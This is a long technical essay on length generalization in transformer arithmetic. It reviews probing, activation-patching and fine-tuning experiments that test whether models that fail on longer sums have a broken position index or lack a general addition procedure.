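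All the practice tasks have to stay within 20 digits. *Extrapolation by Association* shows that practising carry-free addition on longer numbers can help a model do ordinary addition on longer numbers too, so practice beyond 20 digits might repair the fault that the experiment is meant to find. Even practice within 20 digits could change how the model adds. To check, the experimenter could train a second model on addition alone and see whether it fails at the same lengths.

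The remaining risk is that the model looks up digits one way to return them and another way to add them. An experimenter could test this at trained lengths by disabling the attention heads the model needs to return both digits of a column. If the model can still add, its success at returning digits from longer numbers is no evidence that it can find them when adding.

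## Does the model still represent which digit is which?

A model may find digits differently when it copies than when it adds, so some researchers examine its internal vectors while it adds. If the vectors no longer encode each digit's column once the numbers are longer than those it was trained on, the position index has probably broken.

The usual tool is a linear probe. It takes a vector h from the model and calculates

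scores = Wh + b

with one score for each possible answer, here the units column, the tens column and so on. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Researchers train W and b on vectors whose columns they know, and leave the model itself unchanged.

### From short sums to long ones

Suppose a model trained on sums of up to 20 digits fails at 30. In ordinary notation, the vector at the 4 of 4826 cannot encode that digit's column, because the column depends on how many digits follow and the model has not processed them yet. If the numbers are written backwards, with the ones digit first, a digit's column is its place in the number.

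The experimenter runs the model on many sums of 1 to 20 digits, records the vector at every digit of the second number, and trains a linear probe to predict each digit's column from its vector. After checking the probe on new sums of the same lengths, the experimenter applies it, without further training, to sums of 21 to 30 digits. The experimenter also trains a new probe on other sums of 21 to 30 digits to test whether the vectors still contain the column in some linear form.

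The second number matters because a digit's column there depends on the length of the numbers as well as the token's position. The eighth token is the hundreds digit if the numbers have four digits, the tens digit if they have five and the units digit if they have six. In the first number, written backwards, the column is the same as the token's position.

The column probe is informative only if it beats two comparison probes, one given only the digit and the other only the token's position. These show how well the column can be guessed without the model. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) used a stricter check on digits in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*. They trained their position probes on the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on 0 to 4, so memorizing digits could not help.

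The experimenter should also probe every layer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that when models track the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements, the result of a longer series becomes readable only in deeper layers. An experimenter who probes only one layer could therefore conclude that the model has lost information that becomes readable in a deeper layer.

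### Four possible results

| Old probe on long sums | Fresh probe on long sums | What probably happened | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The column information survives in its usual form | Missing algorithm, but only weakly |
| Fails | Succeeds | The information survives in a changed form | Broken position index |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone from that layer, or is not in a linear form | Broken position index, if the model relies on this information |
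| Succeeds | Fails | The fresh probe had too little training data | Neither |

The last result points to a fault in the experiment, because the fresh probe could have learned the same weights as the old one.

When only the old probe fails, the later layers may also fail to read the signal, because they too learned to read it in the form it takes in short sums. But later layers are not linear, so they may handle a change that a linear probe can't.

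Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, found a position signal that changes in this way. They averaged a language model's vectors at each position over thousands of texts, which left mainly the part that depends on position. In a model without position encoding, trained on 2,048 tokens, these averages changed sharply beyond position 2,048. When the researchers replaced them in one early layer with averages from the trained range, stretched to cover the longer text, perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell from over 1,000 to 15.6. That is not far above the original model's 11.9 at the trained length.

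The later layers could therefore still use position information in a familiar form. But the researchers supplied the correct positions, so the result does not show that the model had kept track of them.

A case from speech recognition is closer to the test with the old probe. *Aligner-Encoders* (2025) trained a second decoder on the frozen layers of a speech recognizer. The recognizer transcribed only part of a recording 1.5 times as long as any in training. The second decoder still gave some probability to the missing part, roughly in order but crowded towards the end. This is a single example, and such a decoder can extract much more than a linear probe can.

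### Columns that the probe cannot name

A probe trained on columns 1 to 20 can output only those 20 columns, so it will get every digit beyond column 20 wrong, even if the model represents the later columns perfectly. A fair test of the probe therefore uses only the lowest 20 columns of the longer sums, which leaves out the columns where the model is most likely to fail.

Using a separate probe for each position has the same limit. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained six probes to read the numbers at six positions in a sequence, and none of them could read the number at a seventh position.

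A probe that predicts a number instead of choosing from a list could return 25. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes a linear probe of this kind, which estimates how many tokens a model has left to write. But a linear probe fitted to columns 1 to 20 would extrapolate in a straight line. If the model represents columns along a curve, the estimate for column 25 could be wrong even though the information is there.

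A probe could also take pairs of digits, one from each number, and predict whether they share a column. The answer is either yes or no, whatever the length of the problem. If the probe scored each pair with a learned dot product, as attention does, it would also be closer to the lookup that addition needs.

### Position information without a position encoding

Models can contain position information that didn't come from a positional encoding. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) probed language models with 1.3 billion parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. The probe chose among all 1,024 positions. It was a two-layer network, so it could extract more information than a linear probe.

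In the model without a position encoding, the probe did no better than guessing at the first layer, but it could estimate positions within four layers. By the middle of the network, its estimates were about as accurate as in a model with learned absolute embeddings. They were less precise for tokens later in the text, as expected from a counting signal that changes less with each token.

Zuo and colleagues found that some of this information does not require training. They measured how similar the vectors at different positions were in small models without position encoding, including one for three-digit addition. Before training, a token's vector after one layer was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens in 99 percent of comparisons. Neighbouring tokens attend to almost the same earlier tokens, so the averages they receive are alike. Researchers should therefore also run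 a probe on an untrained copy of the model, because any success there cannot come from learning.

This similarity becomes less useful in long inputs. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, consider a layer that attends evenly to all earlier tokens. The similarity between its output at position i and its output d tokens earlier is about

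√((i − d + 1) / (i + 1))

For tokens ten places apart, this gives 0.72 at position 20 but 0.995 at position 1,000, where they are almost indistinguishable.

Dawes and colleagues also studied hybrid models, in which some layers attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens and the others have no position encoding. In these, similarity continued to fall with distance inside the window, however long the input was. They cite earlier work by Puvvada and colleagues, who could recover absolute positions with probes in ordinary models without position encoding but not in hybrids. A failed position probe therefore does not prove that the index is broken, because the model may represent distances between tokens instead.

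### Information that the model does not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in a vector, but later layers may not use it. The probe may even compute the information itself from other values in the vector. Suppose the vector at a digit of the second number contains the token's position and, separately, the length of the first number. A linear probe can subtract one from the other to get the column, even if the model never does.

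*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that a probe can read information that a model doesn't use. The study trained linear probes to read a running count in six language models, then shifted the models' vectors along the directions that represented the count. This changed the answer in only three of the models.

To test whether the model uses the position information it acquires, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before the one it had to predict. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, and they concluded that it does. However, shuffling destroys the order of the preceding words while leaving the predicted token's own position unchanged. A model that relied only on word order would also do much worse, so the result does not show that this model uses the absolute positions the probe found.

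### Column sums in Qwen3-4B

*The Shape of Addition* applies probes to Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that uses one token per digit, while it makes mistakes in arithmetic. In sums of three 10-digit numbers, where the model wrote the leading digit of the answer first, it got 86 percent of digits right but only 28 percent of whole answers. With three numbers, the digits in a column add up to between 0 and 27, and the incoming carry is 0, 1 or 2.

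The researchers stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so that earlier mistakes could not cause later ones. They concentrated on the vector in the final layer just before the model wrote the fifth digit. Linear probes could read several quantities from it:

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model is about to write | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column sum, before any carry | 98.6% |
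| Incoming carry | 96.8% |
| Correct answer digit | 94.9% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% |

A more powerful, three-layer probe predicted the full column sum, from 0 to 27. It was right 89 percent of the time on a set in which half the model's digits were wrong, while guessing would be right less than 4 percent of the time. Even if all the probe's mistakes were on digits the model got wrong, it would have recovered the column sum for about 79 percent of those digits.

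The vectors formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write, and within each cluster they separated according to the incoming carry. Vectors whose column sums ended in the same digit lay along a path through neighbouring clusters. For column sums ending in 1, the path ran from the digit 1 with no carry to 2 with a carry of 1, then to 3 with a carry of 2. Most errors lay in the gaps along these paths, and about 93 percent of the wrong digits were off by one. The researchers found the same ordering in the original vectors, so it was not just an effect of flattening them into a two-dimensional map.

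They then used the column-sum probe to separate two kinds of error. When the probe still recovered the correct column sum, the vectors lay close to the boundary between neighbouring digits, where a wrong carry would put them. When the probe failed to recover it, the vectors were scattered over more distant regions and followed no single path.

A repair experiment roughly indicates how common each kind of error was. The researchers combined the probe's column sum with the true carry for every answer digit, and this corrected 69 percent of the model's wrong digits. A correct column sum and a correct carry always give the correct digit, so the probe must have had the wrong column sum for the other 31 percent. Carrying was the larger problem, as the researchers say, but a substantial minority of errors may have begun with the column itself.

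### What a recovered column sum shows

A column sum depends only on the digits in that column. Suppose one column contains 8, 3 and 6, which sum to 17, and the next contains 4, 9 and 1, which sum to 14. If the probe reads 17 from the vector just before the model writes the first column's digit, attention must have carried the 8, 3 and 6 to that vector. With random digits, a lookup in the wrong column would produce the right last digit only one time in ten.

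This is good evidence that lookup worked at that column, but the model may still have missed the columns that decide the carry. The vector may also contain digits from several columns, because the model needs them to work out the carry. The probe learns to select the right column's digits from these, even if the model does not.

Reading out the last digit of the sum is better evidence of addition than reading out the full sum. If a vector contains two digits separately, even a linear probe can add them to get the total, but it cannot get the total's last digit this way. Both 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 end in 0, while 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 end in 5, and no linear probe can distinguish the first pair of sums from the second using only the individual digits. The 98.6 percent accuracy for the last digit therefore suggests that Qwen3-4B had already combined the digits.

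### Probes beyond the trained length

*The Shape of Addition* does not test untrained lengths. The numbers in its main experiments all have ten digits, and the probes are trained and tested at the same length. The paper also uses 12-digit numbers, but with a different model, Qwen3-8B.

No probing study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether a model still represents a digit's column in numbers longer than those in training. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) covers three-digit sums. The probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) decode a number's size, not the positions of its digits. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) examines neurons at lengths not seen in training, but in a task without digits. Its model was trained on sequences of up to 20 steps, and accuracy fell from 99 percent at 20 steps to 24 percent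 at 24 and zero at 30.

A column-sum probe would suit the missing experiment because its labels don't include column numbers. When a model adds two numbers, every column sum is between 0 and 18, so column 25 requires no new labels. The experimenter could train linear probes on addition problems of up to 20 digits and apply them when the model is about to write column 25 of a longer answer. If the probes consistently return the sum of column 24 instead, the index is off by one column. If newly trained probes can recover both digits of column 25 but not the last digit of their sum, the model has probably found the digits but has no rule for adding them there.

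## Can patching activations show that the procedure still works?

A probe can show that a vector contains the right digits, but not what the model would do with them. Activation patching tests this more directly, because the researcher swaps in an activation from another run and then lets the rest of the network continue as usual. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if the swap restores the correct output, the activation carries information the model needs for the task.

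For a model that fails on longer sums, the decisive test would be to patch the right digits into the part of the network that combines them, at a position the model wasn't trained on. If the model then produces the right answer digit, its procedure for combining digits works at that position, and it only lacks a way to find them.

No published study appears to have done this with addition. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) patches activations in Gemma 2 during "off-by-one" addition, where every answer is one too high, but does not cover longer numbers. Four other studies come closer to the decisive test, though only one involves multi-digit addition.

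### Three ways to deliver the digits

Suppose a model trained on three-digit sums writes its answers backwards. For 4826 + 1357 = 6183 it should write 3, 8, 1, 6, but it writes 3, 8, 1, 1. To write the 6, it has to add the 4, the 1 and the carry from 8 + 3.

A researcher can force attention onto the correct column by overwriting the attention weights, so that the heads that look up digits read the 4 and the 1, and any head that looks up the carry reads the hundreds column. The vectors at those tokens, the feed-forward networks and the position signal at the place where the model is writing stay the same.

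Another option is to replace the position signal and let the model do its own lookup. If an activation h is the sum of a position part p and a content part c, the researcher can subtract the p of the untrained position and add the p of a trained one, leaving the content and the weights the same. The researcher has to do this both where the model is writing and at the digits being added, so that the thousands digits get the signal for hundreds, the hundreds digits get the signal for tens, and so on. If only the writing position got the hundreds signal, the model would look up the 8 and the 3 and write 1 again. With all the signals shifted, the model is in effect adding 482 and 135, and the hundreds digit of 617 is 6, the digit it needs.

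The researcher could also run the model on 482 + 135 and copy the vector from the step where it writes the 6 into the long sum. This leaves the weights and every other vector in the long sum unchanged.

These are the digits the model should write next after each patch:

| Patch | General procedure, broken index | Separate rules for three columns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Attention forced onto the right digits | 6 | 1, or another wrong digit |
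| Position signals from trained columns | 6 | 6 |
| Whole vector from 482 + 135 | 6 | 6 |

Only forcing attention separates the two explanations. Patching in position signals from trained columns does not, because a model with position-specific rules would apply its rule for the hundreds. The transplant also fails as a test, but for a different reason.

### Patches that contain the answer

A feed-forward network processes each vector separately, so it turns the vector from 482 + 135 into the same output as in the short sum, wherever the researcher puts it. Late in the network, that vector already contains the 6, so the model would write 6 even if it had no rule for a fourth column.

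A better transplant contains only the digits. The researcher would replace the output of the attention heads that look up the digits and leave the long sum's position signal in place. The digits could come from two different sums, such as the 4 from 412 + 325 = 737 and the 1 from 233 + 124 = 357. Neither sum contains a 6, so a model that outputs 6 has probably added the 4, the 1 and the carry in the fourth column. If it outputs 5, it has added the digits but left out the carry. The researcher would have to repeat this with many pairs of digits, because a random digit would be right one time in ten.

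Taking the digits from two sums works only if separate heads read the two numbers. Duan and colleagues found that in their model, trained on six-digit sums, one head tracked the digits of the first number and another tracked those of the second. Both heads stopped tracking the digits correctly beyond the trained length.

### Corrected attention in addition

Duan and colleagues then tested whether the right attention would be enough for longer sums. In one experiment, they interleaved the digits of the two numbers, so that matching digits were next to each other. They also blocked attention to everything in the input outside a small window around the current column. They trained new models this way, again mostly on six-digit sums, with different position signals:

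| Position signal | 6 digits | 10 digits | 60 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines and cosines, ordinary position numbers | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sines and cosines, position numbers that repeat every three tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

In the first row of these results, the model used ordinary position numbers and could read only the correct column and its surroundings, yet it got every ten-digit sum wrong. This does not fit Duan and colleagues' conclusion that the right attention is all a transformer needs. The model may have learned separate rules tied to the position numbers, had a general rule that unfamiliar position numbers disrupted, or confused neighbouring tokens within the window. The researchers mention only "some bad interaction" between the window and the encoding. The same combination was perfect at 60 digits on the simpler task of adding 1 to a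 number.

Their other method, attention bias calibration, takes the correction from a trained model and needs no interleaving:

1. Train an ordinary model until it is nearly perfect on short sums.
2. Average its attention scores over many of those sums. On a grid of answer positions against input positions, the high scores form straight lines.
3. Extend the strongest lines to cover longer sums, and block attention everywhere else.
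4. Train another model on the same short sums, with this pattern added to its attention scores.

The new model got 99.8 percent of 60-digit sums right, while the ordinary models had scored zero at ten digits. It was trained only on short sums, and these were enough for it to learn a procedure that works in columns far beyond the trained ones. This is strong evidence that faulty attention is a large part of why ordinary transformers fail to add longer numbers.

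It is much weaker evidence that the failing model already had a working procedure. Duan and colleagues put the corrected attention into a new model, which learned to add with the correction in place. A general rule may be easier to learn for a model that can read only a few digits at a time than for one that can read the whole sum. The second round of training took only a hundredth to a tenth as long as the first, but this doesn't show that the original model had a working procedure, because the attention pattern had already solved much of the problem. The direct test would be to add the same pattern to the original model without further training, which Duan and colleagues do not report doing.

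### New position signals in a failing model

Dong and colleagues did repair a failing model without training it, though the task was predicting text. Their replacement of position vectors in a language model without position encoding, described earlier, uses the formula

new activation = h − p + αp̂

where p is the average activation at a position, p̂ is its stretched replacement from the trained range, and α is a multiplier slightly above 1.

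They left the first four tokens unchanged because later tokens depend on them for position information. When they did remove the position part of those four tokens from the attention calculation, perplexity on ordinary-length text rose from 7.6 to over 1,000. Removing their content raised it only to 8.2. So the model uses a signal in the averages, which a probe alone could not have shown.

The replacement position vectors contain no information about the particular text, so after the patch the later layers still had to predict each word from the text itself. The large drop in perplexity at 4,096 tokens, twice the trained length, is therefore good evidence that the model could still predict text and that its position signal was at fault.

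The patch also made the model worse at the trained length, where it needed no repair, raising perplexity from 11.9 to 13.5. With a stronger setting that reached 8,192 tokens, perplexity was 28 at the trained length and 74 at 8,192. The researchers tried several layers and settings before choosing, and a less careful choice might have made an intact model look broken.

Position would also be harder to separate from content in sums than in ordinary text. Almost any word can occur at position 50 of a text, so the content averages out. In a three-digit sum, the fourth token is always the plus sign, so the average at that position would include the plus sign. A researcher would have to replace the signal only at digits and average over sums of one length, because the same token position can belong to different columns in sums of different lengths. Stretching the signals would also place some digits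 between two columns, so it would be safer to use the signal of a single trained column.

### Does the model use position to find things?

Replacing a position signal makes sense only if the model uses that signal for lookup. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio et al., 2026) tested whether a model does this on a retrieval task. The input lists coloured shapes, then gives each shape an item label, and the model must find the item for a given colour. A 12-layer transformer with rotary encoding had perfect accuracy with up to eight objects, the most it had trained on, but averaged 37.2 percent accuracy with more.

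To see how the model connected colours with items, the researchers used interchange interventions, a form of patching in which lookup by position and lookup by content give different answers. In a simple version, one input lists a red circle and then a green triangle, the other lists them in the opposite order, and both ask about red. The researcher copies an activation from the second run into the first. If that activation means "the second object", the model will now give the triangle's item, but if it means "the red one" or "the circle", the model will still give the circle's item.

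In the final layer, the model trained only on text relied almost entirely on position. The researchers also blocked attention between selected pairs of tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. The results fit a method in which the colour in the question receives the position of the matching colour in the list, each item receives the position of its shape, and the model chooses the item whose position matches.

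Further training on images of the shapes made the model match content instead, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 percent. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted filler tokens into the text training data, so the model saw higher position numbers but no extra objects. Accuracy rose to 57.5 percent, even though the model still relied mainly on position. Unfamiliar positions therefore seem to explain part of the original failure.

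However, Buzeta and colleagues ran the interchange tests on lists of up to eight objects. These tests show which signal the model used when it was right, but they do not show that this signal went wrong on longer lists. The task also has no arithmetic, and the repair would not work for ordinary addition, where matching content does not help because a 4 could be in any column.

The method would be useful for addition. In 826 + 357, a researcher could replace the position signal at the hundreds step with the one from the tens step. If the model then writes the tens digit, 8, again instead of the hundreds digit, 1, the signal selects which column the model computes. Confirming this at trained lengths would give the researcher a better reason to replace the same signal in longer sums.

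### A transplant beyond the trained length

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) reports the clearest successful patch on a model that fails at longer lengths. It studies looped transformers, which run the same few layers repeatedly. Each input consists of a starting point in an artificial network of facts and a list of relations to follow one at a time, as in "Ann's mother's employer". The three-layer models had no position encoding and were trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens (a starting point and 11 relations).

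One of the models stores its current place in the network in the vector at the end marker. On each pass through the layers, the end marker attends to the next relation on the list. The vector at a relation changes once the model has used it, and this change works as a cue for which relation comes next. The researchers measured the average change at relations 5 to 11, all within the trained range, and then tested the cue at relation 14 in inputs of 20 tokens:

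| Vector at relation 14 | Correct next step |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.8% |
| Replaced with its already-used version | 9.4% |
| Already-used version plus the average difference | 93.8% |
| Already-used version plus a random change of the same size | 9.4% |

The cue therefore has the same effect beyond the trained length, and the random change shows that the repair depends on the direction of the change. But the researchers had caused the damage being repaired, and the model could already handle relation 14 in most cases, so the experiment does not explain why the model fails on longer inputs.

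Another experiment did repair a natural failure. The model's final answer was correct for 100 percent of 12-token inputs, 70.3 percent of 20-token inputs and 1.6 percent of 30-token inputs. Liang and colleagues paired 20-token and 30-token inputs that shared their first 19 relations. Just before a given step, they replaced the end marker's vector in the longer run with the one from the shorter run. Across steps 12 to 19, all beyond the training range, accuracy on the next step rose from 5.5 to 83.6 percent, almost the same as in the shorter runs. Attention to the correct relation also recovered, although the researchers did not change any attention weights.

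The transplanted vector holds the model's current place, and the model still has to apply the next relation to it. In a related test, the researchers took the vector from a different input. At step 14 of 20-token inputs, the model applied the receiving input's next relation to the other input's place 95.2 percent of the time. The transplant could not have contained that result, which depended on a relation in the receiving input. This test resembles the one with digits from two different sums, and it is good evidence that the procedure for following a relation works beyond the trained length.

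It is less clear that the fault was in a position index. A whole vector can carry several things, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, so the transplant may have restored the current place, the model's ability to find the next relation, or both. These experiments involved no arithmetic, and although another of the study's tasks uses arithmetic with remainders, none uses multi-digit addition. A looped transformer that makes one pass per input token also differs in kind from the models that usually fail at addition.

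### Failed patches

A successful patch is evidence that the procedure still works, provided the patch does not contain the answer. A failed patch is weaker evidence that the procedure is missing, because the model may have been unable to use a vector from another context.

Liang and colleagues found this problem in a second looped model, which stores each intermediate result at the corresponding relation. When they transplanted a vector from an input that had reached the same correct place by a different route, the probability of the correct next result fell from 0.745 to 0.344. The vector contained the right information and the model's procedure worked without the patch, so the transplant itself must have caused the drop.

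The age of a vector also mattered. When the researchers transplanted an intermediate result soon after the model computed it, the expected next result had a probability of 0.65. When they took the same result five passes later, the probability was only 0.04, even though the result was still readable from the vector in 97 percent of cases. Adding the average difference between the newer and older vectors raised the probability to 0.70. Someone who tried only the older vectors could have concluded that the model had no rule for the next step.

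A control at trained lengths would help rule out such damage. The researcher would first transplant digits between three-digit sums, for example by putting a 4 and a 1 into the hundreds column of 826 + 357. The tens column carries nothing, so the model should then write 5 in the hundreds place. If it doesn't, the patch is too disruptive to show anything about longer sums.

If the patch works in all three trained columns but fails in the fourth, a missing rule becomes more likely. But the untrained position signal is still present and could disrupt a general rule, as it may have done in the window experiment. Replacing that signal as well could let the model use a separate rule for the hundreds. The researcher would therefore also need to test whether the columns share a rule, for example by leaving 7 + 8 out of one column during training.

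## If a little training repairs the failure, was the procedure already there?

Researchers can also train the model a little more, instead of patching its activations, and see how quickly the failure disappears. Suppose a model has learned to add from millions of sums with up to 20 digits and fails at 30. If training on 50 sums of 30 digits fixes it, the model seems to have already known how to add, because 50 examples could hardly teach addition from scratch. The extra training would have adjusted only the position index.

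However, the model could already do some addition. It may have had separate rules for 20 columns and learned from the 50 sums to use them as one general procedure.

### Abilities that come back quickly

The best evidence for the first view comes from models whose abilities researchers knew in advance. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built some transformers with the compiler Tracr and trained others on artificial languages. A typical ability was counting a given letter in a string. They then fine-tuned the models on another task, such as counting a different letter. Where the original ability seemed lost, a few steps of training on the original data brought it back. Removing a few weights or neurons could also restore it, and a linear probe could still recover the old answers from the network. Fine-tuning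 had left the ability in place and added a small change on top, which the researchers call a wrapper.

But those models had already done the task they relearned so quickly, whereas a model that fails on 30-digit sums has never added numbers of that length. Jain and colleagues themselves define an ability only over a certain range of inputs. Their example is an 8-bit adder circuit, which adds numbers of up to 8 bits but overflows on larger ones and gives a well-formed but wrong answer.

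One of their tasks also allows a shortcut. In the fine-tuning data, the counts of the new letter and the old one always differed by the same amount, so a model could keep counting the old letter and add a constant. This works only while that difference holds. A quickly repaired adder might also have found a shortcut, so researchers need to test it on sums that differ from the repair examples.

### What fifty long sums can teach

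Even a small set of long sums can contain the whole addition table. Fifty sums of 30-digit numbers have 1,500 columns. If the digits are random, there is about a 90 percent chance that these columns include all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry.

Each new column occurs only 50 times, so the model sees at most 50 of that column's 200 cases. If it then gets the other cases right, it must be using a rule from other columns, but it could have started sharing rules between columns during the repair.

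*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for fine-tuning in general. A model with a hidden ability and a model without the ability can both score zero at first and improve with more data, so accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples needed do not cleanly separate the two cases. A single example can also remove much of a model's uncertainty about the underlying rule. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the similar point that good demonstrations can pass on behaviour the model would not have produced by itself.

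Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of how much a model learns from the new data:

excess description length = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the average test loss of the finished model. Measured in bits, a random guess at a 30-digit answer has a loss of about 100. A model that guessed at ten such sums and then added perfectly would have absorbed about 1,000 bits. The full addition table, with a digit and a carry for each of the 200 cases, takes at most 864 bits, so the model could have learned all of it from those ten sums. A model that added perfectly after one sum would have absorbed only about 100 bits, too few for the table, although a short general rule might take fewer than that. Some of the early loss can also come from not yet knowing the format, such as how long the answer should be.

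Controls are more informative than the speed of the repair alone. Researchers can train a second copy of the model for just as long on familiar sums, to see whether any further training would have helped. They can also train a new model on only the repair examples, to see whether those are enough to teach the task. This comparison needs many runs, because Zhao and colleagues found that random starting weights alone can determine whether a model succeeds on longer inputs. Researchers can also restrict which parameters the repair may change, and test the model at lengths that the repair examples did not include.

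### Successive repairs to a small adder

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, used targeted training to analyze a failure on three-digit sums. The first model had one layer, vectors of 16 numbers and learned absolute position embeddings. It trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums cover every local digit rule. The model got 92.0 percent of them right, but only 0.08 percent when each number had an extra leading zero, as in 049+007=0056.

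Untrained position vectors explain only part of this drop, because just the last three of the 12 tokens in the new layout use them. The other tokens also moved, and the answer now starts at the ninth token, where the model had learned to write the last digit.

Shintani then added the same 10,000 sums in the new layout to the training data. Accuracy rose to 44.3 percent on that layout but fell to 58.9 percent on the old one. On real three-digit sums, such as 241+320=0561, the model still scored zero.

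In all the training sums, the hundreds digits of both numbers were 0. The hundreds digit of the answer was therefore 1 if the tens produced a carry and 0 otherwise, and the model seemed to have learned to write only this carry. Shintani calls this treating the hundreds digit as a carry flag. To test the idea, Shintani took models that had trained on both layouts and gave some of them extra sums aimed at this mistake. Others got an equal amount of extra data that only repeated familiar sums. The table gives the range of results over three kinds of three-digit sum:

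| Extra training | Whole answer right | Top two digits right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.7% | 0 to 4.1% |
| Repeats of familiar sums | 0 to 1.2% | 0.1 to 2.1% |
| Sums aimed at the carry flag | 2.5 to 4.5% | 30.5 to 68.9% |

Before the targeted training, the models scored the carry higher than the true hundreds digit. The targeted training reversed this order. Training on the repeated sums did not, so the reversal came from the content of the extra sums rather than the extra training time.

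The models still got few whole answers right, because they rarely wrote the correct lower digits after the correct upper ones. Starting from a model with repaired carries, Shintani compared four more training sets of equal size. Training on the upper digits alone hardly helped, and training on the lower digits alone helped somewhat. The model did best when trained on the lower digits together with the correct upper digits, getting 54 to 70 percent of three-digit sums right, compared with 31 to 42 percent for the control. The ranking was the same for a larger, two-layer model, which reached 72 to 75 percent.

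In this larger model, when the top two digits were right but the answer was wrong, the tens digit was nearly always the only error. That digit tended to be too low if the tens column produced no carry and too high if it did. A last set of examples aimed at this error gave 82.2 percent accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands, compared with 66.4 percent for a control, and beat the control in nine of ten paired runs.

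These results suggest that a model can have both faults at once. The failure on sums with extra zeros points to the position index, although rules tied to fixed positions could also cause it. The carry flag looks more like a missing algorithm, because the model could now handle many small sums in the new layout but its training had never required it to add hundreds digits. Repairing the layout therefore exposed a second fault. Lookup may have contributed to this fault too, because the targeted training also shifted attention from the lower digits towards the upper ones.

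Shintani found these faults in a series of tiny, related models rather than in a single model. The later stages used a different position scheme and then a larger network. The study is a single-author preprint that relies on answers, output scores and attention patterns, without a full circuit analysis. The models could read only 13 tokens, and a four-digit sum in this format takes 15, so the experiments cannot show whether any of the repairs would work on longer numbers.

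### Adding long multiplications

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues used multiplication to test how far a repair spreads. They trained six-layer transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits. With every position encoding they tried, the models were almost perfect at the trained lengths but got nothing right when the first number had six digits.

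The researchers first repaired a trained model by fine-tuning it on about 1,000 examples with 35-digit numbers, but it could then no longer multiply five-digit numbers. Next, they trained a new model on 5,000 short examples with 50 long ones mixed in from the start, a method they call priming. This model multiplied both short and long numbers almost perfectly. Priming failed with fewer than 25 long examples.

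The model had only fifty long examples, but it trained on each about 1,500 times. Jelassi and colleagues say that even 500 long examples would be far from enough to teach the task by themselves, so the short examples must have contributed a great deal. That does not show that a model trained only on short examples already had a general procedure, because the long examples were in the training data from the beginning and could have led the model to a different solution. The learning curves support this possibility, since models without priming learned the answer digits one at a time, while primed models learned several together.

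Fine-tuning tests more directly what the finished model could do, and it needed 20 times as many long examples. The model also lost its old ability, which suggests that the training replaced part of its method instead of extending it. But fine-tuning without short examples can cause such forgetting even when the original procedure was general.

Priming with 35-digit numbers helped only at 35 digits. Priming with only even lengths taught the model only even lengths. Getting more than 95 percent accuracy at every length took 500 examples spread over all lengths from 6 to 35.

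Missing rules for the higher columns do not easily explain why a model that can multiply 35-digit numbers fails at 34 digits, because the shorter numbers have no extra columns. A faulty position index can explain the failure, because each number started at a fixed position and was padded at the end, so the position of its units digit changed with its length. Rules tied to positions counted from the left would have the same effect. Priming also needed ten times as many long examples with absolute encodings, which suggests that position was part of the difficulty.

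### Repairs without longer examples

If the repair training leaves out longer problems, it cannot teach the model how to solve them. But most methods for extending a language model's context include longer inputs in this training. Chen and colleagues, for example, followed position interpolation with 1,000 training steps on longer inputs.

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removed the rotary encoding from trained language models and trained them further at the original input length. One model, with 360 million parameters, had originally trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens. Its score on a test that hides a fact in a longer text rose from 0 to 74.9 percent. The model never trained on longer inputs, so it must have learned how to retrieve facts by training on inputs of ordinary length.

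But the extra training used 30 to 120 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion in the original training, and it could change every weight. The model recovered 95 percent of its normal performance after fewer than 5 billion tokens. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in a 120-billion-parameter model. The quick recovery is evidence that most of the model's abilities survived the change, but this evidence covers only ordinary lengths.

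Gelberg and colleagues also trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch. At twice the training length, the rotary model scored zero on three retrieval tasks. When they removed the encoding near the end of training, the model scored 28, 42 and 23 percent. A control model that never had a position encoding scored 9, 36 and 21 percent with the same amount of training. The control model matched most of the improvement on the second and third tasks, so that improvement need not come from a procedure the rotary model already had.

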